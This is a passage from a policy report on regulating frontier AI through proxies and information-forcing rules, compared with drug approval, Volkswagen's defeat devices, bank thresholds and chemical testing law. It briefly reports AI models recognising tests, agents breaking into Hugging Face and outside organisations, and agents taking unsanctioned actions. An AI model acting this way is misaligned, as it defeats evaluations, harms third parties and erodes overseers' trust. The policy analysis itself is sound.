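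Accelerated approvals are also often confirmed without evidence that patients live longer. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* looked at 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 of them (61%), every confirmatory trial had a surrogate endpoint as its main measure. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 uses of cancer drugs with accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020. The FDA had accepted the benefit as verified for 51 of them, but only 27 had evidence of longer survival, so at least 24 of the verified uses had none. Some of those drugs may have helped patients in other ways, such as by relieving symptoms.

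Cancer drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.15 years to go from accelerated to full approval, while the others took 3.70 years, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Effective drugs may produce clear results sooner, but companies also have little reason to hurry a trial that could take a drug off the market. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

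### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car makers traditionally measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. This test was much more closely linked to harm than a count of heartbeats, because it measured the pollutants themselves. The fixed pattern made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise.

Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. These figures come from *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces US emission standards and calls such software a "defeat device".

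The first of these cars were from the 2009 model year, but the EPA did not accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. The inquiry started after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Even a large penalty is a weak deterrent if a company doesn't expect to be caught, and the official test would not have revealed the violation.

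A week after accusing Volkswagen of using defeat devices, the EPA said it would start screening cars for them. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in September 2017, using portable instruments attached to the car. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly to allow for measurement error and partly to give manufacturers time to bring road emissions closer to that limit.

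AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose. The model that Apollo Research studied apparently began mentioning tests more often without anyone intending it. The threat of a fine can deter a company from deciding to cheat. If the behaviour is a side effect of training that the company doesn't know about, the threat can't prevent it, but could still give the company a reason to look for it.

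The nearest AI equivalent of a road test is to give a model the same task in a test and in ordinary use, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend. This is harder than road-testing a car because anyone can borrow a car and drive it with an instrument attached to the exhaust pipe, but outsiders usually can't watch a company's internal agents at work or obtain a closed model without its safeguards.

### The asset threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

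Bank supervisors use size much as AI laws use training compute. A bank's total assets are easy to measure and give a rough idea of how much damage its failure could do. After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve did so in 2019, though its requirements were weaker than those these banks had faced before.

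Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. It was below the new threshold set by Congress but well above the Federal Reserve's threshold of $100 billion, which it had crossed in June 2021. Long transition periods meant that several important rules still did not apply to it. Its first official stress test, an exercise that estimates how a bank would cope in a crisis, was not due until 2024.

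A 2023 Federal Reserve review estimated that under the old rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023, and would have had to act. But depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of roughly 85% of its deposits. Somewhat larger reserves could hardly have met withdrawals on that scale, so the better argument for the old rules is that they might have forced the bank to fix its problems sooner. Even that is uncertain because, as the review notes, the bank might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid some of the rules.

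Other measurements also misled supervisors, who often judged the stability of smaller banks by the share of funding that came from "core" deposits. Silicon Valley Bank scored well because this measure included the large, uninsured accounts whose owners later withdrew their money. The bank also had some control over its figures. In April 2022, when it was over its internal limit on interest-rate risk, it changed its assumptions about how long deposits would stay instead of reducing the risk.

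Supervisors had plenty of warning signs despite these faults. The bank had 31 unresolved safety findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make it fix some of them, but the bank failed before they delivered it. The 2023 review partly blamed the 2018 law and a change in policy that led staff to collect more evidence before acting.

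Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top official for bank supervision, commissioned a second review, which concluded instead in September 2026 that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). It attributed them partly to a culture in which some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history", and the Federal Reserve had released only its preliminary findings. But both reviews describe supervisors who waited too long for more certainty. A trigger that automatically imposes a duty can prevent such delays if the threshold is in the right place.

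Thresholds also affect how companies behave. Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) reports that mid-sized banks have put off mergers for fear of crossing one. Banks say crossing the $100 billion line can cost tens of millions of dollars a year. According to American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*, Bowman has complained that a fixed threshold classifies a bank by size "regardless of its activities, business model, or risk profile". Newsom made much the same objection to SB 1047, which selected AI models by size and cost.

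In October, Bowman said the Federal Reserve would consider a way to update its thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Five-year updates may be often enough for an economy that grows by a few per cent a year, but they would be far too slow for AI. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would grow roughly a thousandfold in five years.

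### Conditions for a regulatory proxy

These cases suggest four conditions for regulating by proxy. The proxy should have a causal link to the harm, so that lowering the measurement also lowers the danger. Someone should later check the proxy against the harm itself. The regulated company should not control the measurement, and the regulator should be able to revise or withdraw the rule when the evidence changes.

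None of the AI proxies clearly meets all four.

| Proxy | Causal link to harm | Later checks | Independence from the company | Ease of revising a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Indirect and weakening | Against test scores, not harm | Low, since developers report their own figures | Good in the EU, where the Commission can change the number; harder where it is in a statute |
| Capability tests | Fairly strong for hacking, weaker for biology | Against uplift trials and some real attacks | Good only if outsiders have full access | Poor if the law names a particular test |
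| Uplift trials | Closer, but with harmless stand-in tasks | Against real attacks, which are rare in biology | Good for independent trials | Slow, since a new trial can take months |
| Forecasts and risk models | None of their own; they depend on their inputs | Only for short-term or partial predictions | Good if the regulator chooses the experts | Good, since experts can revise their estimates |
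| Incidents and near misses | Strong if the event lies on a path to serious harm | Against later incidents | Low, since companies usually detect and report them | Good after a thorough investigation |

Using training compute to choose which models to test is easier to defend than making it something for developers to reduce. A regulator who took a distilled model's low compute total as proof of safety would repeat the mistake that CAST exposed, which was to assume that improving a substitute measure reduces harm.

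Capability tests can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about viruses, and its score on a virology test falls from 60% to 5%. If a user can undo the refusals with a little more training, the danger has barely changed. This is another reason to test models without their safeguards.

Regulators can partly make up for the lack of outcome data by checking each proxy against one closer to the harm, comparing training compute with test scores and test scores with uplift trials. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial checked the written virology test this way, making it the closest AI equivalent of CAST. But it was much less conclusive, because only nine people completed the core sequence, while CAST's final report had 89 deaths to compare. Even a larger trial would measure a proxy, as did the confirmatory drug trials that used another surrogate endpoint.

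### Where the comparison with AI fails

Drugs and cars produce plenty of outcome data. Heart patients die often enough for researchers to compare two groups within a year, and an instrument can measure a car's exhaust on every trip. The worst AI harms would be far too rare to measure this way. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3%. By the formula used earlier for the size of uplift trials, a regulator counting epidemics to learn whether AI had doubled that risk to 0.6% a year would need about 7,800 years of observation without AI and another 7,800 with it.

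Banking is a closer comparison, because large banks seldom fail and each failure has several causes. The Federal Reserve wrote in its 2023 review that separating those causes is "quite difficult from a single event". Three years later, officials were still arguing about whether the 2018 law had contributed to the failure, even though investigators could read the supervisors' files and interview the staff. A single AI disaster could easily lead to the same argument, so legislators should not assume it would settle which proxies had been right.

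Smaller harms are more common, so regulators could use them to check some of the proxies. Hacking is the best place to start because intrusions are frequent, though the results might not apply to the largest cyberattacks if those have different causes. Scoring near misses, as nuclear regulators do, would supply some of the missing evidence, but AI developers don't yet have the failure data to do this.

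AI rules also mostly use proxies for the opposite purpose from accelerated approval. The FDA uses an encouraging measurement to let a drug onto the market early, and patients bear much of the burden if the measurement was misleading. An AI regulator would usually use a worrying measurement to impose a duty. A false alarm would then burden developers and their customers, while the public would bear the risk of a missed danger.

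This changes who has a reason to delay the later check. A drug company may be slow to finish a trial that could end its sales, and a regulator may be slow to finish a study that could end its restriction. Legislators could make the restriction expire on a fixed date unless the regulator produced new evidence for it. But developers hold much of that evidence, so unless the law also required them to hand it over, they could end the restriction by withholding it until the deadline.

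## Rules that make companies produce evidence

An information-forcing rule requires anyone who has evidence about a danger, or could produce it, to disclose it. Because it is a process rule, legislators can justify it with weaker evidence than a ban would need. Such rules matter because often only the company that makes a product can find out whether it is dangerous, and the company may be better off not knowing.

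### Why evidence stays missing

Suppose a product will earn its maker $100 million and has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would do $500 million of damage to the public. A $1 million test would reveal the defect, and the company would then have to withdraw the product. The company expects to earn $100 million if it doesn't test and $89 million if it does, because it would pay for the test and have a 10% chance of losing the $100 million. The test would spare the public an expected $50 million in damage, but the company expects to earn $11 million more without it.

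These made-up figures leave out lawsuits. A company that expected to pay for all the damage would want to run the test, since the damage would cost it $50 million on average. But victims often can't prove what harmed them, and a written finding helps them by showing that the company knew of the danger. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore discourage a company from testing.

Publishing results also gives competitors free test methods and fixes, and a company that reports a problem may look worse than a rival that never checked. Some companies share data anyway, but they can stop. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X, formerly Twitter, ended free access to its data for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024.

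### The main tools

Companies produce new evidence when they are required to test, but a disclosure rule only requires them to share what they already have. Disclosure rules alone can backfire, because a company that must report any danger it finds has another reason not to look for dangers. Record-keeping rules preserve information that may matter later. Giving outside researchers access lets people with no stake in the product choose what to study, and protecting whistleblowers helps reveal what official reports omit.

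A stronger tool is a default rule that restricts the company until it supplies the data. If the company in the example could not sell its product without the test, it would run the test, because it would expect to earn $89 million by testing and nothing otherwise.

The 15 measures that Casper and colleagues propose for AI rely mostly on documents.

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
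| Facts about the model | Registration; intended uses and basic details; computing resources |
| Risks and precautions | Internal risk assessment; independent risk assessment; plan to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Scrutiny of the documents | Full copies for regulators and redacted ones for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its peers' |
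| Other measures | Labels on AI-generated content; whistleblower protection; incident reports |

In February 2025, they counted nine of these measures as fully adopted in the EU and only one, a government institute, in the United States. California and New York have since passed laws that include several more. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare developers' documents.

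Outside researchers need protection as well as documents. They usually have to get around a model's safeguards to measure how easily people could misuse it. Doing so breaks most developers' terms of service and could lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which would protect researchers who follow agreed rules and report flaws responsibly. The United States already has similar protections for cybersecurity research.

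A law could also make developers and outside testers disclose who paid for a test, how long the testers had and whether they were free to publish bad results. But tests before release don't show what happens afterwards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 AI companies in 2024, found them least open about how people used their released models. Monitoring reports and a register of harmful incidents would help provide this information, provided the law defined what counts as an incident and who must report it.

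### Whether documents make companies careful

Casper and colleagues argue that compulsory documentation also changes how companies behave. If a court can later read that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, the company has a strong reason to deal with it. They call this the "7D effect", for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". "Discoverable" means that the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see the documents. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 case about the Ford Pinto's fuel system, as an example of a company losing partly because of its internal documents about risks.

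A duty to keep documents stops companies from protecting themselves by writing less down, but they can still write vaguely. Letting courts compare companies' documents would help, because an unusually thin risk assessment would look careless. The comparison would help less if every company's lawyers settled on the same thin format. Casper and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but they don't measure whether compulsory documentation has made any industry safer.

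The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits, but its record is not very encouraging. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and note that they don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Some audits have still been blunt. Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Publishing the audit findings evidently was not enough to make the company fix the problem.

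### The circle in American chemical law

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA generally needed evidence about a chemical before it could require companies to test it. It had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that production and exposure were high. But it often needed the tests to show the risk. The EDF, an American environmental group, called this a "Catch-22".

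*Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 (about 0.3%) of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals in the first 14 years of the Toxic Substances Control Act, and had not finished assessing those.

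Companies did not have to test new chemicals unless the EPA had issued a specific rule. According to the GAO, companies introduced about 700 a year, and the EPA predicted their toxicity from chemicals with similar molecular structures. Charles Auer, a senior EPA official, defended the lack of compulsory testing. He estimated that a company would have to spend about $250,000 on data for each new chemical before knowing whether anyone would buy it. This is a reasonable objection to requiring a full set of tests for every product, but it is weaker against requirements that grow with sales.

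The EPA also asked companies to supply data voluntarily. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, companies volunteered data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large amounts. For more than 200 other high-volume chemicals, they did not agree to supply it. The voluntary program still covered far more chemicals than the EPA had managed by compulsion. However, companies could decline, and the EPA had no way of knowing whether the missing chemicals were the more dangerous ones. In 2013 the EPA still lacked the toxicity and exposure data it needed for 58 of its 83 priority chemicals, according to Chemical Processing's *Government Accountability Office Attacks EPA Program*.

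In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to require tests. The agency gained the power to demand them by a simple order, instead of a full rulemaking, whenever new information was "necessary" for a risk evaluation, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court. The EPA issued its first such order in March 2020, for a pigment used in car paint. By March 2022 it had used the power only three times, by its own count (2022).

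The Vinyl Institute, an industry group, then challenged one of the orders in a dispute over what "necessary" meant. EDF and NWF (2023), in a brief supporting the EPA, argued that the institute's approach would require the EPA to find risk before ordering tests meant to evaluate it. In 2024 the court set the order aside because the EPA had not justified it well enough. The EPA can still order tests, and did so for another chemical that October, but it must now justify each order more carefully.

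The reform did little for outsiders who wanted particular tests. Four North Carolina groups asked the EPA to require tests of 54 PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) that were probably common in their area. The EPA said it was granting the petition, but chose its own programme for testing PFAS as a class. The groups argued that this was in effect a denial, but the Fourth Circuit (2024) held that courts could not review a petition the EPA had granted.

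An AI law would create the same circular problem if it let a regulator demand tests only from developers whose models the regulator could already show to be dangerous. A compute threshold avoids this because the duty to test applies even if the regulator knows nothing about the model's abilities.

### No data, no market

The EU's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, generally makes companies responsible for supplying data, as the GAO noted. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, with safety data, before selling it. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, from basic toxicity tests to studies of effects on reproduction.

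This partly answers Auer's objection, since a chemical sold in small amounts needs few tests. But tonnage, like training compute, measures scale rather than danger, so a very toxic chemical made in small amounts may get less testing than a harmless one made in bulk.

By the last deadline for older chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances, but the data was not always adequate. The European Chemicals Agency first checked only whether a registration was complete, and the regulation expressly excluded data quality from that check. The agency had to examine at least 5% of registrations more closely, and the EU raised that minimum to 20% in 2020. When German government scientists reviewed registrations in the highest tonnage band, they found roughly a third fell short of the legal requirements. Many companies had also used data on similar substances instead of running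 new tests, which the law allows if they can justify it.

The made-up example suggests why quality suffers. Suppose the company could satisfy the law with a weak test that also costs $1 million but catches only one defect in five. Its chance of having to withdraw the product would be 2%, so it would expect to earn $97 million, $8 million more than with the good test. If the regulator examined 5% of tests and always spotted the weak ones among them, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to remove that advantage. If it examined 20%, a fine just above $40 million would be enough.

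So REACH was much better than the American law at making companies submit data, but a regulator also needs the staff and expertise to check the data. Checking would be harder for frontier AI, because few people outside the companies know how to judge a test of the newest models.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. First, platforms must let eligible researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and likes. Second, researchers vetted by national regulators can get internal data, such as what individual users saw or the results of experiments on recommendation algorithms. This second route has been open since 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

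X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications for access to public data, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to figures Bruns cites. The figures are rough because they come partly from researchers' own reports. The European Commission has fined X in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act.

Access to internal data had produced no research in almost a year. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). There were still no approvals in mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the data researcher Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*,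 2026).

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe the rejection of their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and learned nearly four months later that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They could not prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, which decides on requests to TikTok. The regulator also wanted stronger evidence of data security and a better justification for the data requested.

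Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They treated the request like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. They also think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. Platforms were not the main cause of this failure, since the application never got far enough for TikTok to hand over any data.

Even approved researchers have to ask for specific data without knowing what a platform holds. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data to help, but Weller considered these superficial. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, though it must propose another way to provide the data. Since platforms supply the data themselves, researchers will need to check it against sources such as advertising registers and court documents, as a Commission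 official acknowledged in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données*.

Regulators can avoid the vetting problem by demanding data themselves. In February 2026 the British regulator Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. X said complying would cost it millions of pounds. On 30 October the High Court rejected the companies' claim that the demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*. The dispute lasted eight months, longer than the time between many frontier model releases.

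The European system will soon cover ChatGPT. In August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large search engine because it can search the web, and extra duties will apply from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers should then be able to apply for OpenAI's internal data on, for example, how ChatGPT affects its users' mental health. If regulators approve, they could start such studies much earlier in the product's life than researchers did with Instagram.

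### Free speech and compelled disclosure

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a standard from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*.

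In 2024, a federal appeals court denied this lenient treatment to two California laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online services assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The court treated the assessments as compelled speech even though they would have gone to state officials and not to the public. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that platforms report how they defined contested categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

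In the first case, the court suggested that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks might be acceptable. It objected to the duty in that case because companies had to judge which speech was harmful. That distinction favours rules about training compute, test scores and incidents, which are mostly facts about a company's own product. A duty to explain how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is more vulnerable because it requires an opinion on a disputed question. A developer could also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, so a report on the dangerous ones resembles the assessments the court blocked.

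Legislators could lower the legal risk by requiring a company to report only the results of specified tests, not its interpretation of them. But the regulator would then learn less about why the company thought a model was safe, and courts would have less of the reasoning that Casper and colleagues want them to compare.

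## Reporting, testing and audit duties for AI developers

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed rules that require frontier AI developers to assess the risks of their models, publish or file the results, and report serious incidents. Developers still mostly choose their own tests.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the template for the other two state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does if so. The developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must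 send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers less time to report incidents than California does and requires large ones to fund a new office to oversee the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

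In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A voluntary Code of Practice describes these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, before putting the model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

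| Law | Evidence developers must produce | Who sees it | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk assessments, a report on each model before release, incident reports | The AI Office; the public gets summaries only where needed to reduce risks | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
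| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | The public sees the framework and transparency reports; the Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, but the new state office gets the confidential filings | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
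| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The public also gets a redacted audit report; the state emergency agency gets the confidential filings | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU penalty figure comes from RiskTemplate's *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations* (2026), and the Commission has been able to impose the penalty since 2 August 2026. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of $300 million, far more than the American penalties. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 53 minutes of that company's revenue, so it is unlikely to change the company's decisions by itself, although a public lawsuit by the attorney general might. According to JD Supra, New York's legislature originally passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them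 to a tenth of those amounts.

### Which dangers count

The three state laws all define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

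The words "single incident" exclude gradual harm, such as the harm critics attribute to social media. If a chatbot slowly worsened the depression of a million users, no single event would reach the threshold. The definition also mostly leaves out human hackers who use AI as a tool, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. RAND's hacking trial measured how much AI helps such hackers. A developer that found substantial uplift in a similar trial could argue that the law didn't require it to report the result.

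The laws address marginal risk by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, their term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. Otherwise, each model in a series could be excused for adding only a little danger to the one before.

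### The intrusions of summer 2026 as a test

California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and when Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury
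- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The intrusion at Hugging Face probably injured nobody and almost certainly did less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could plausibly apply. That clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. Even so, OpenAI could probably defend a decision not to report. It could argue that an agent can get past a restriction without deceiving anyone, and that the intrusion did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

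Anthropic's breaches fit the clause even less well. A model that attacks a real company because someone misconfigured the test might not have deceived its developer. Anthropic disclosed these breaches voluntarily, some of them months later. Even if the law had covered them, the delay might not have broken it. The 15 days start when the developer discovers a breach, so a developer that monitored its agents poorly could discover one months late and still report it on time.

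The New York and Illinois laws would not have closed this gap had they been in force, because they use the same four categories of incident. Their shorter, 72-hour deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for developers to delay reporting by claiming uncertainty. But the deadline applies only to events that count as incidents under those categories.

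New York's original bill would have better covered an agent that hacks an outside company during a test. It required reports of events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways the user had not requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version adopted California's narrower definition.

The broader wording was a problem because agents often do small things that nobody asked for. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of its runs. At that rate, a developer with a million runs a day could have to consider up to 82,000 events a day, most of them trivial. Legislators could reduce the number by borrowing from nuclear regulators and requiring a report only when an event gets past most of the protections against a serious harm. Both companies' intrusions would probably qualify, since the agents reached real systems outside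 the company.

The EU's Code comes closest to covering the intrusions. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the Act excludes models that a company is using for research or development before placing them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A company might therefore have to report a breach by a model already on the market but not the same breach by a more capable, unreleased one. The state laws have no such exclusion, and their reporting forms include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

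It is also unclear how serious a breach has to be. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* says the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Commission's draft guidance defines such incidents by results such as death or serious harm to a person, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. The Commission has tried to make companies less nervous about reporting. Its incident report template states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

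To catch incidents they might otherwise miss, the Code's signatories must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). A victim who notices an intrusion can disclose it whatever the developer does, but if the victim never notices, the public will probably learn about it only if the developer or one of its employees discloses it.

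### What the duties have produced so far

The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported under California's law. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that there were no serious incidents, that the law's definition excluded the ones that occurred, or that companies did not report them.

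The legislature made the reports confidential because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes a working method of getting past a model's safeguards. But the yearly summary contains only anonymised, aggregated information, which may be too vague to help other developers fix the same weakness. The state can pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies and other state agencies, but the law does not require it to warn other AI companies. NASA's reporting system filled a similar gap in aviation.

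New York's regulator has more freedom to improve on this, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including some about what happened after an incident. It could therefore require developers to share lessons with one another without a new law.

The transparency reports are already public, but their content depends on the company's size. A developer below the $500 million revenue line only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which don't show whether the model is dangerous. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It can comply by including this summary in a system card, a document that leading developers were already publishing with new models.

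The effect of California's SB 53 is difficult to measure because OpenAI and Anthropic published long system cards before the state required anything. Their recent system cards are therefore weak evidence that the law works. The legislature found that the major companies had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. If SB 53 is producing new information, the change should be largest at the companies that used to publish least. A researcher could check this by comparing those companies' documents from 2025 and 2026.

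Most independent checks of quality have come from outside these laws, and some, like METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, needed the developer's approval before publication. AI developers' own reports could be clearer than the ones platforms publish under the Digital Services Act, because a hacking score is easier to state plainly than a platform's effect on society. However, the state laws don't require the reports to be readable.

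In Europe, the most detailed evidence goes to the AI Office, so outsiders can't judge its quality. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Information requests could be particularly useful because the regulator chooses the questions. If the Commission had used one after an intrusion, it could have asked how the company isolated its tests, even if the event didn't meet the definition of a serious incident.

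### Self-chosen tests

The state laws require each framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but they don't set those thresholds or name any tests. This avoids tying the law to a benchmark that may soon be obsolete, but it lets developers decide how demanding their own obligations are.

A company can be liable for a penalty if it breaks its own framework, which puts developers that make specific commitments at a disadvantage. If one developer promises to test every model for 200 hours without safeguards, another promises to test "as appropriate", and both test for 100 hours, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication makes the change visible, and the laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements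 about catastrophic risk. However, statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so a developer that honestly reports the results of a badly designed test would not break this rule.

The EU goes further. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The AI Office receives a report before each model goes on sale, so it can question a weak test while there is still time to run a better one.

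### What an Illinois audit can establish

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls.

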